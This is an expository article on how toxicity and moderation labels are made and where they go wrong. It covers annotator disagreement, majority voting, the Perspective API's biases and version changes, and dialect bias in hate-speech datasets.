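# Toxicity and content-moderation labels as noisy supervision for language models

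## How toxicity labels are made, and the ways they can be wrong

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be rude, hateful or otherwise harmful under some definition of those words. News sites and forums use these scores to help moderators sort comments. Developers of language models use them to filter toxic text out of training data, to reward or penalise what the model writes during training, and to grade the finished model. If developers grade a model with the same classifier they used to filter its data or score its outputs in training, the grading will not reveal mistakes the classifier introduced earlier, because it makes the same mistakes when grading.

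The classifier learns to reproduce labels that people have given to comments. These annotators, also called raters, are mostly crowdworkers who earn a few cents per item. They make mistakes, and they also disagree in good faith. A dataset usually records both the same way, as minority votes.

### From a comment to a training label

Civil Comments, a large public collection of comments on news articles, includes the comment "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale." Annotators saw each comment by itself and labeled it very toxic, toxic, unsure or not toxic. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) quotes a definition from earlier work on such datasets, in which a toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make you leave a discussion". This leaves much to the reader's judgment, because people differ in whether "tattle tale" would make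 them leave. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) reports that 36.6% of the annotators called this comment toxic.

Dataset builders then turn the votes into a label. A majority label, or hard label, keeps only the answer that most annotators chose, here "not toxic". A soft label keeps the proportions, here 0.366. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues compared three toxicity datasets in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021). They found that HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus keep the majority label, while a dataset from the Google unit Jigsaw keeps the share of toxic votes. If four of five annotators object to a text, the first two datasets record "offensive" and the third records 0.8.

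The soft label holds more information, but it is less reliable when few people have annotated a text. Arhin and colleagues found that the number of annotators per text in the Jigsaw data ranged from 3 to 4,936. If one of three annotators objects to a text, its toxicity is 0.33, while a text that 100 of 1,000 annotators object to scores only 0.10. The first text therefore looks more toxic because of one person's judgment.

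The last step is to train a classifier on thousands or millions of labeled texts so that it can score new ones. With majority labels, the tattle-tale comment gets the same label as a thank-you note, and the training data doesn't show that more than a third of the annotators objected to it. Xenos and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on the share of toxic votes gave better detection than training on majority labels.

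The choices researchers make before anyone votes also shape the labels. For *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) ran five rounds of pilots before settling on a broad definition of toxicity. To qualify, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had to match the researchers' answers on at least seven of eight test comments. Those who passed earned 3 cents per comment, could label at most 50, and could skip any they could not decide. Three people voted on each comment, and the majority determined the label. A test like this excludes people who do not read the instructions, but it also excludes careful readers who judge the test comments differently from the researchers, which removes some disagreement before the dataset exists.

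### Slips, shared misreadings and differences of judgement

Label noise means incorrect labels on items that have a correct one. It has two forms that behave very differently, and people easily confuse both with differences of opinion.

A random error is a mistake unrelated to the text or to other annotators' mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an annotator who does not find "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive but marks it offensive once because they are tired or distracted, then marks it not offensive when they see it again.

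A systematic error is a mistake that many annotators make in the same direction on the same kind of text. Xenos and colleagues give the example "Keep the hell out". Anyone who sees this comment alone will probably think it is hostile, but the comment before it was "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" More annotators would not have helped, since they would all have lacked the same context.

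When annotators differ in judgement, neither has made a mistake. In another constructed example from Chew and colleagues, one annotator always labels "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. Both understand the sentence equally well, but they have different thresholds for what counts as offensive.

Chew and colleagues borrow from survey research and treat each label as a measurement. The label that annotator i gives to text j on occasion t depends on several things at once:

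Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μ is the reading of the text that people broadly share, and δ is this annotator's stable departure from that reading (the "ridiculous" case). β is the text's ambiguity or difficulty for any reader, ρ is the annotator's habits across all texts, and σ is a momentary slip. β produces systematic error if a difficult text pushes most readers the same way, and something close to random error if it leaves each of them guessing.

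A single round of votes cannot separate these terms. Suppose two annotators both find sarcasm offensive, but one habitually fails to hear it. On "Whatever you say, boss", the dataset will record one vote each way, as it does for the two people who honestly differ over "ridiculous". Telling the cases apart requires going back to the annotators. Chew and colleagues used a dataset that included this step. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices, then two months later judged the labels and explanations, including their own. A label that its own annotator later rejects is an error by that annotator's standard. Chew and colleagues also modelled which labels the other annotators accepted. A single shared truth is a fair model of the task if acceptance depends mostly on the item, but there are probably several truths if it depends on who is judging whom. The sent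 pairs tested logical inference, so the result is weak evidence about toxicity labels, and running the test on a toxicity dataset would require the same second round.

Language models that label text also make systematic errors, which researchers can test for by changing one word and having the model label the text again. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5 to label 1.25 million Civil Comments posts. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd had judged non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single crowd annotator, judged against the majority of the others, the figures were 6% and 10%. Part of the gap arises because Haiku flags more comments overall (22%, against the crowd's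 7.6%). But when Yue and Vance compared seven language models at the crowd's rate, every one still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none, so adding a second model to check the first would have caught few of these errors.

### Missing context and vague instructions

Both of these faults in the task can cause slips, shared misreadings and differences of judgement. Without the rest of the conversation, "Oh, that's just perfect" might be delight or sarcasm, and the same person may guess differently on two days. Everybody misreads "Keep the hell out" in the same way. For other comments, annotators fill in the missing conversation from their own experience, which differs from person to person.

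Vague instructions have a similar effect. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) points out that definitions of hate speech vary with research aims, legal frameworks and platform policies, so annotators rely on their own. Annotators also guess at what the labels are for. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which annotators judged either whether outfits had certain features or whether the same outfits broke a dress code forbidding those features. Annotators were less likely to report a violation than to report the features. An annotator who thinks a "toxic" label will get somebody banned may similarly hesitate to use it.

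Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested how much context affects toxicity labels. They gave 250 random comments from the discussion pages behind Wikipedia articles to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw each comment alone, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the earlier comment it replied to. Each comment received three judgements per group. With context, the majority label changed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine became toxic and four stopped being toxic, so the toxic share rose from 4.4% to 6.4%.

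The two groups disagreed on five per cent of the comments. Most comments are harmless under any reading, and these account for nearly all the agreement. The group without context called 11 comments toxic and the group with context called 16, but only seven comments were labelled toxic by both. This difference would greatly change what a classifier trained to find toxic comments learns.

Context may not have caused all 13 changes. A third group shown the comments without context would also have disagreed with the first group now and then, but the experiment had no such group. The nine-to-four split also doesn't establish that context shifts labels more often in one direction, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time if changes were equally likely either way.

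Later work found the opposite, with context lowering toxicity labels more often than raising them. Xenos and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Wikipedia study, showed annotators 10,000 Civil Comments posts together with the preceding post. The share of toxic votes fell for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest, while the majority label stayed the same for 94.7%. They call this consistent with the earlier study, though the earlier counts showed the reverse. The new annotators came from a different platform, and there were five per post instead of about ten, so some of the change probably reflects the different annotators. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) cites a relabelling of 8,000 tweets in which the abusive share dropped from 18% to 10% once annotators saw the whole preceding thread. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021),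 too, most corrections went from toxic to non-toxic, because the surrounding conversation was mostly friendly or neutral. Context changes labels in all of these studies, but they differ in where the comments came from, how much of the conversation annotators saw and who the annotators were, and nobody has a general rule for which direction the labels will move.

Madhyastha and colleagues found that context can make a comment seem more or less toxic depending on who reads it. Their 1,500 comments all came from Reddit, where moderators had removed them, though not always for toxicity. For a batch of 500, the researchers recruited separate groups of annotators by political orientation and showed some of them the title and image of the original post. Context raised the share of comments that a majority labelled toxic from 27.4% to 34.8% among left-leaning annotators and from 23.4% to 31.0% among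 those in the centre, but lowered it from 10.2% to 4.8% among right-leaning annotators. Each worker could label up to 50 comments, so as few as 30 people could have supplied all of one group's labels, and the percentages are not reliable estimates of what the left or the right thinks. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that context only corrects errors, since that should have brought the groups closer together.

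### What agreement statistics measure

Dataset papers usually report how far annotators agreed, corrected for the agreement that luck alone would produce. Fleiss' kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the proportion of pairs of annotators who gave a text the same label, and Pₑ is the proportion to expect if everybody voted at random with the overall frequencies of the labels. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement (one minus observed over expected disagreement), and copes with missing votes and graded scales. In the Wikipedia study alpha was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. In the batch that Madhyastha and colleagues used to compare men and women, kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when annotators saw the context.

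These numbers depend heavily on how common toxicity is. Suppose annotators agree on 92% of pairs. If half of all votes are "toxic", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. If 5% of votes are "toxic", two people voting at random at that rate would agree 90.5% of the time, and the same 92% gives a kappa of 0.16. Xenos and colleagues report 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.84 on posts that nearly everyone found harmless. They used a variant of kappa that fixes chance agreement in advance, regardless of how often annotators actually vote "toxic". This is a legitimate choice, but it means that their 0.84 and the 0.20 from Reddit measure different quantities.

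A low kappa means that annotators agree little more than they would by chance. Careless workers, ambiguous comments, or two groups of thoughtful people with different standards could each be the cause, and kappa alone can't distinguish between them. When kappa fell in the Reddit study, the extra material may have given annotators more to disagree about, or it may only have made the task more tiring.

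High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct either. If every annotator misreads "Keep the hell out" in the same way, they agree perfectly. Yue and Vance measured a related problem. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so a labeller that overreacts to the word will find that toxicity rises with depth. In Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points per level, while in the crowd's labels it fell by 0.12. Kappa measures how many labels differ but not which ones, and Yue and Vance proved that a labeller could agree with the crowd at a kappa of 0.9, far above Haiku's, and still find anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

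### What a majority vote does to errors

The usual remedy for unreliable annotators is to hire more and take a majority vote. Suppose each annotator errs with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong when at least two err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. If p is 20%, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time with three annotators and 5.8% with five.

Suppose instead that 60% of annotators share a misreading of some kind of comment, and that the voters are drawn at random from the whole pool. The formula is the same, but p is now above one half, so taking a majority vote makes an error more likely than relying on a single annotator.

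| Votes per comment | Label wrong, if each annotator errs 20% of the time | Label wrong, if 60% of annotators share a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 68.3% |

With enough votes the middle column approaches zero and the right-hand column approaches 100%. Voting removes random error and strengthens shared error.

A real dataset contains both kinds of comment. Suppose nine in ten comments are ordinary and one in ten is prone to the shared misreading. With one vote per comment, 24% of labels are wrong, and a quarter of those errors come from the misreading. With five votes, only 12% are wrong, but 57% of those errors come from the misreading. This matters for training because a classifier can average out scattered errors over many examples, but it tends to learn an error that always occurs on the same kind of text as if it were a rule.

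Differences of judgement do not fit into the table. If 60% of people find a comment offensive and 40% do not, collecting more votes makes it more certain that the label will be "toxic", but whether that makes the label more correct depends on what "toxic" means.

### What a correct label could be

The correct label could mean a fact about the text, such as whether "Keep the hell out" refers to a film. A model that makes better use of the conversation can get this right even when a hundred annotators get it wrong.

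The right answer could instead be the share of a population that would call the comment toxic. Annotators are then a sample of that population, and often an unrepresentative one. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and whiter than the country as a whole. The sample is also small. If 40% of the population would call a comment toxic, a majority of three random voters will still call it toxic 35% of the time. A model trained on millions of votes might predict the population's view better than the three votes on a single comment do, but it could not be more right than the population, because the population's view defines the right answer. When Yue and Vance call Haiku's flags false, they mean false by the crowd's judgement.

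"Correct" could also mean that a label properly applies a written rule, such as a platform's policy. Under this definition, the annotators' feelings about a comment don't determine the correct label, and a model can outperform the annotators by applying the rule more consistently. Where the rule is ambiguous or doesn't cover a comment, nobody can say which label is correct until someone amends the rule.

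Dataset creators often do not state how they treat disagreement among annotators, and default to the majority vote. Plank (2022) objects to this default in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from plausible variation, where annotators give their best judgement and more than one answer is reasonable. She argues that assuming a single true answer makes sense for whether a picture contains a bird, but often does not for whether a comment is toxic. Taking the majority label discards this variation. Removing the comments on which people disagree also discards it, and she cites evidence that training only on high-agreement examples can make a model worse. She wants dataset creators to publish every annotator's labels, and models to be trained and evaluated on them. She also notes that most researchers who share her view still score their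 methods against majority labels.

There is still a decent case for using a single label. Spam and inattention are common in crowdwork, and keeping every vote means keeping spam and careless answers too. Plank lists distinguishing errors from real variation as an open problem. Moderators also have to make a single decision about whether to leave a comment up or take it down. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, describe a compromise they call weak perspectivism, in which researchers collect many views of each item and then combine them into one label, for instance by a weighted vote. This suits a system that must act, but somebody still has to decide whose votes count more. Fleisig and colleagues argue that this decision should at least be explicit, since people can contest a stated rule far more easily than the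 average of an anonymous crowd.

The claim that a model judges better than the labels it learned from is not definite until someone chooses one of these meanings. Suppose a classifier learns that "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" is not toxic, as the majority of the first group of annotators held, and a stronger model trained on the classifier's labels flags it as toxic. The stronger model is wrong according to those labels. But the comment was a reply to "Oh Don you are soooo predictable", and four of the five annotators who saw the two together called it toxic, so the stronger model is right by their judgement. If the target is the share of the first group who objected, the best answer is a score of about 0.37, and a confident verdict either way is wrong. If the target is a platform rule that forbids only threats and slurs, the original label was right.

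## Civil Comments and the Perspective API

The "tattle tale" comment belongs to one of two large datasets that Jigsaw labelled for toxicity. The first came from Wikipedia and the second from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. Jigsaw also runs Perspective, a free API that other programs can call to get a toxicity score between 0 and 1 for a piece of text. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective launched in 2017 and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times and other publishers built it into their comment systems, and it became the standard measure of toxicity in research. Jigsaw will close Perspective at the end of 2026.

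### Labels from Wikipedia talk pages

Wikipedia's editors argue on talk pages attached to articles and user accounts. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected 63 million comments from the English talk pages. Paying people to label them all would have cost too much, so they had a small part labelled and trained a classifier on it to score the rest.

A majority of annotators saw a personal attack in only 0.9% of 37,611 randomly chosen Wikipedia comments. To include more attacks, the dataset adds 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, with five comments taken from around each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. By these figures, about 13,200 of the 13,500 attacks in the dataset come from the blocked users, so a classifier trained on it has very few examples of attacks that went unpunished.

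Workers on Crowdflower, a crowdwork site, answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They could answer that it attacked the recipient ("you suck"), attacked a third party ("Bob sucks"), quoted somebody else's attack, contained some other kind of attack, or contained none. Wulczyn and colleagues had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one with the highest agreement. This is a sensible way to find a clear question, but it favours wordings that leave people less room to differ. At least ten people labelled each comment, after a test excluded roughly the worst 2% of workers. Agreement was still only 0.45 by Krippendorff's alpha, which the researchers describe as in line with similar studies.

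Ten votes per comment allowed them to compare soft labels with hard ones. If seven of ten annotators see an attack, the soft label is 0.7 and the hard label is 1. During training, the classifier adjusts its score q to reduce the cross-entropy loss

H(y, q) = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q)

where y is the label. When y is 0.7, the loss is lowest at q = 0.7, so the classifier learns to predict the share of annotators who would object. When y is 1, the loss is lowest at q = 1. Since a classifier cannot tell similar comments apart perfectly, its score after training on hard labels settles near the proportion of similar comments that got the label 1.

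Classifiers trained on soft and hard labels can give the same comment very different scores. Suppose 30% of people would object to each of a thousand similar comments, ten people vote on each, and five objections are enough for the label "attack". A classifier trained on soft labels should give these comments about 0.30. Only about 15% of them will get the hard label, so a classifier trained on hard labels should give them about 0.15. If 70% of people would object, the scores are about 0.70 and 0.95.

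Wulczyn and colleagues trained four types of classifier on each kind of label, and soft labels did better for all four. For the best type, the rank correlation between its scores and the share of annotators who objected rose from 0.59 with hard labels to 0.68 with soft labels. This is not very surprising, since hard labels don't record that share. But the minority votes included in soft labels also helped the classifier predict the majority's verdict. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment, rose from 0.959 to 0.966.

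### Civil Comments and the 0.5 cut-off

Civil Comments shut down at the end of 2017 and left its comments in a public archive, which Jigsaw then paid people to annotate. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan et al., 2019) describes 1.8 million of these comments. The other common figure, 2 million, includes two test sets of 97,320 comments each, according to TensorFlow's listing for *jigsaw_unintended_bias*. For 450,000 of the comments, raters also recorded which genders, religions, ethnic groups and other identities the comment mentioned. Most comments had between three and ten raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

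Each released label is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, so anyone who needs a yes-or-no label has to pick a cut-off, and the obvious one is 0.5.

If four comments have ten raters each and receive zero, four, five and ten toxic votes, a cut-off of 0.5 labels the first two non-toxic and the last two toxic. The comments with four and five votes get opposite labels although they differ by only one vote, while the comment with four gets the same label as the one with zero, and the comment with five the same label as the one with ten.

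Near the cut-off, the label also depends heavily on which raters voted. If 45% of the public would call a comment toxic, ten randomly chosen raters will give it a score of 0.5 or above about half the time. Later searches of Civil Comments found some labels that are plainly wrong, but a hard label near 0.5 can be arbitrary even if every rater was careful.

### What a Perspective score means

The usual description of a Perspective score follows from these labels. VentureBeat explains that if seven of ten people rate a comment as toxic, a model might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. On this reading, the score reflects how many people object but not how strongly they object.

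Many users have read the score as a measure of severity rather than the share of readers who find a comment toxic. Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*, a guide to a version of Civil Comments for linguists, tells readers that the higher the percentage, the more toxic the comment. Suppose one comment calls somebody an idiot, and 95% of readers find it rude. Another mentions the school that somebody's children go to, and half the readers take it as a threat while the other half take it as small talk. The first comment scores 0.95 and the second 0.50, but most people would rather receive the first. Readers probably do agree more about extreme abuse than about mild rudeness, so the score will often rise with severity, but the way it is calculated doesn't guarantee this. Perspective has a separate attribute for severe toxicity, but most of the research that Hartmann and colleagues describe doesn't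 use it.

A Perspective score is not even a reliable estimate of the share of people who would object to a comment. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real comment sections. Suppose that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in such a collection are toxic. In Civil Comments, where 8% of all comments are toxic, only about 17% of the comments with that score would be toxic, if the classifier otherwise behaves the same way. Reading 0.7 as a 70% chance of toxicity would then overstate the probability by a factor of about four.

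Jigsaw's definition of toxicity has problems too. Hartmann and colleagues found that under the instructions to annotators, a comment counted as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, whereas the published definition seems to require both. They also cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that toxicity keeps some readers around.

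Researchers also used the scores to measure things other than toxicity, such as hate speech and political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test that compared Perspective with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The highest F1 score at any cut-off was 0.33 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that were flagged. Some of this failure is due to researchers choosing the wrong tool, since a classifier that is good at detecting toxicity can still be poor at finding incivility.

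### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Early classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data of 127,820 comments, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall. Their test set, drawn from the same source, was 9.6% toxic. If the training data was too, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 38% for "homosexual" and 11% for "black". The classifier had so few harmless uses of "gay" to learn from that it treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

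This can happen even if the annotators labelled every comment correctly, because people on talk pages do use "gay" as an insult. The error arises when the classifier generalises from those comments. If somebody then uses the classifier's scores to label text for another model, the new labels will contain the same systematic error.

Dixon and colleagues tested for the problem with 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. They inserted identity words into templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]", so the correct label never depended on the identity. To reduce the problem, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly to the training data. They matched these passages to the toxic comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. A control model got 4,620 random passages instead, in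 case any extra data would help. These are the average AUCs over ten training runs of each model.

| Training data | Ordinary comments | Template sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random passages added | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With harmless uses of identity words added | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The remedy barely reduced performance on ordinary comments. The gain on the templates looks small because it is averaged over all 51 identity words, most of which had caused few problems.

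Borkan and colleagues compared how the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model and the sixth, which used this remedy, scored sentences containing particular identity words. They calculated the probability that a harmless sentence with a given identity word would score lower than a toxic sentence with a different identity word. In the first version, this was 0.43 for "homosexual", which is worse than chance, and 0.57 for "gay". In the sixth, it was 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay", but harmless sentences with these words still scored higher than other harmless sentences.

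The results were less encouraging on real comments. Borkan and colleagues found that the remedy helped with short comments but made much less difference when they included longer ones. Results for comments about black and Asian people did not improve even when the comments were short, and the added training data had contained no examples for those groups. Developers have to identify each affected word before they can apply this kind of remedy, so it will miss any word they did not think to test.

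Civil Comments has the same imbalance. Raters called 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people and 21% of those that mentioned transgender people. People may write more abuse about these groups, or some raters may have found the subject itself objectionable. The share of toxic votes alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Borkan and colleagues list rater bias among the possible causes of a biased model.

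### German text

Perspective covers 18 languages but has a serious fault in at least one of them, German. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that it gave German text much higher scores than text in other languages. In an initial sample of 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries, the median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 0.023 elsewhere.

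To test whether German tweets scored higher because German speakers are ruder on Twitter, Nogara and colleagues compared the same content across languages. When they machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, the median toxicity score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Because machine translation might soften insults or drop slang, they also translated Italian tweets into both German and English. The German versions again scored higher, while the English versions scored about the same as the Italian originals. Summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are unlikely to contain abuse, showed the same gap between German and English. These results make it very unlikely that the gap was caused by German speakers being ruder.

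Ten values, each repeated to eight decimal places, accounted for more than 10% of all the scores for German-speaking countries, which looks more like a malfunction than a bias picked up from annotators. The researchers checked whether umlauts or particular words explained the pattern, and neither did. They could not inspect the model and never found the cause.

The distortion affected high scores as well as these low medians, so it matters even to a moderator who removes only comments above a high cut-off and might not care whether a harmless tweet scores 0.01 or 0.13. With a cut-off of 0.7, which Nogara and colleagues give as Perspective's own recommendation, a moderator would have removed ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. Across all cut-offs, a moderator would typically have removed more than four times as many.

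Studies that compare countries are the most obviously affected. Nogara and colleagues point to one that found German and Portuguese posts about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones, and another that ranked deutschland.de as the second most toxic domain on a far-right platform. These findings might be true, but Perspective scores are poor evidence for them. A third study used the scores as an input to a new classifier for hate speech in English, German and Hindi, so the classifier may have the same distortion. Hindi scores, by contrast, can be too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

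### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective's models from time to time, with good reason, since slang changes and the early models had known faults. But users could not choose which version scored their text. In 2019, Jigsaw's own researchers could compare the first and sixth versions, but in 2026 Hartmann and colleagues found no public version number to record. Jigsaw announced changes in an online group but said the group could not cover every update.

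In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how changes to the Perspective API affect published results. One of their tests used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers give to language models to see whether the continuations are toxic. The collection came with Perspective scores from the time of its release. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same openings with a later version of Perspective, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues report that about 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way.

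Comparing scores from different versions of Perspective easily leads to false claims of progress. Suppose a team develops a method for making language models less toxic, scores its model's output with the current version, and compares the result with a figure published two years ago. If the newer version is more lenient, the method will appear to work even if it does nothing. To avoid this, the team would have to rescore the older model's output, but many authors copied the published figure instead.

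Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of the models in HELM with a later version of the Perspective API. HELM is a widely used benchmark that compares language models on many tasks, and its toxicity test covered 37 of them. The new scores put the models in a different order. If the update had lowered every score by a similar proportion, the order would have stayed the same, so it must have changed some models' scores more than others'. The later version may well be more accurate, but a ranking that mixes scores from both versions is not valid under either.

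### One tool for labels, filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of research papers to see how much work depended on Perspective, and found 241 papers that used or studied it.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| To grade or probe language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training data for language models | 29 |
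| As the object of criticism | 18 |

One person sorted the papers into categories, mostly from short extracts. A language model repeated the sorting as a check and chose the same category 80% of the time. The team changed only three labels after reviewing the disagreements. The total is fairly reliable, but the split between categories is probably less so.

Critics mainly object that the same tool supplied labels for training data, filtered the text that language models learned from, and then graded the models. If a filter wrongly removes harmless sentences about gay people, a model trained on the remaining text sees few such sentences and may avoid the subject. If the same classifier then grades models, it will score one that never mentions gay people better than one that discusses them normally, which rewards the avoidance that the filter encouraged. Random errors would do much less harm,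 because the grader scores different text from what the filter saw, and its mistakes would fall on both models about equally.

Comparisons with other classifiers can be circular in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues note that toxicity benchmarks are usually labeled under the annotation scheme used for Perspective's training data. A high score on such a benchmark shows that Perspective has learned the scheme, but not that the scheme measures toxicity well.

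It is harder to say how much harm this did in practice. The survey assigns each paper one main use, so it does not show how many models had Perspective as both filter and grader. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative and that they have not measured its size. Experiments that train the same model with and without filtering are a better guide to the practical effect. Hartmann and colleagues also concede that Perspective may look worse than its competitors partly because Jigsaw published its datasets and its own tests for bias, while rival companies published much less. For example, Jigsaw's own staff first raised the criticism of how Perspective scored "I am a gay man".

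### The closure and what replaces Perspective

In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the Perspective API because AI capabilities have evolved, "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area", and it wants to turn to new challenges. The notice mentions none of the criticisms above. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February 2026, will run the service until 31 December 2026, and offers no help with moving to another tool.

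After that date nobody will be able to reproduce a result that depends on a new Perspective score. Hartmann and colleagues therefore scored 77 public datasets and released the results. They submitted 6.2 million texts between May and August 2026 and obtained scores for 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in languages Perspective does not support. The release gives six scores for each text, including toxicity, insult and threat, along with the time of the request and an identifier for finding the text in its original dataset. It includes nearly all of Civil Comments, so anyone can compare Perspective's final scores with the raters' votes.

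Researchers cannot use the archive to score new text, such as the output of next year's language models. It also covers only the model versions running in the summer of 2026, so they cannot use it to recover the scores behind a paper from 2020. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines, which would let researchers score new text and perhaps recover older scores.

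None of the existing substitutes for Perspective meets these requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so switching to it keeps much the same labels. It covers seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without renaming it, which is how the problems with Perspective's retraining began. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that classify text according to a written policy, so users can choose the definition, but results from two teams with different policies may not be comparable.

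Some forums have moved to general-purpose language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one poster reports that customers now sort posts with a language model because they can adapt it to each community. Versions are a problem here too. Another poster in the thread had found an older Gemini model inadequate and was advised to try a newer one. Language models also make new systematic errors, such as the false alarms over the word "you" that Yue and Vance found in all seven models they compared. For research, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open models with a fixed version. Anyone who uses a language model as the judge should publish its settings and full instructions.

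## Tweets in African American English

The labels themselves seem to be wrong for tweets in African American English (AAE), whereas the early classifiers that scored "I am a gay man" as toxic may have learned from correct labels. AAE is a group of varieties of US English that many Black Americans and some other people use. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Perspective API gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the other version 6%. A crowdworker who doesn't know the idiom is likely to make the same mistake, and so are the other workers who vote on the tweet.

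### Dialect, labels and classifiers

Twitter accounts rarely state the user's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used an existing model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census figures for race and ethnicity. The model gives the probability that a tweet is in AAE, white-aligned English or one of two other categories.

They applied this model to two widely used sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. The Davidson dataset has 25,000 tweets, found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech. At least three workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset has 100,000 tweets, and five workers labelled each one as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

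AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data and 0.36 with "abusive" in the Founta data. But workers seldom labeled AAE as hate speech. Its correlation with the hate label was slightly negative in the Davidson data and 0.14 in the Founta data. The Founta figure fell to 0.05 without the tweets containing a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use casually.

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural classifier on each dataset. They tested each classifier on tweets from the same dataset, on 56 million other tweets whose dialect had been estimated, and on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The table shows the results for the labels "offensive" (Davidson) and "abusive" (Founta).

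| Measure | Training data | AAE tweets or Black authors | White-aligned tweets or white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, among tweets that annotators had not flagged | Davidson | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| | Founta | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of the label, by estimated dialect | Davidson | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| | Founta | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Average probability of the label, by stated race | Davidson | 20.0% | 13.5% |
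| | Founta | 10.8% | 7.4% |

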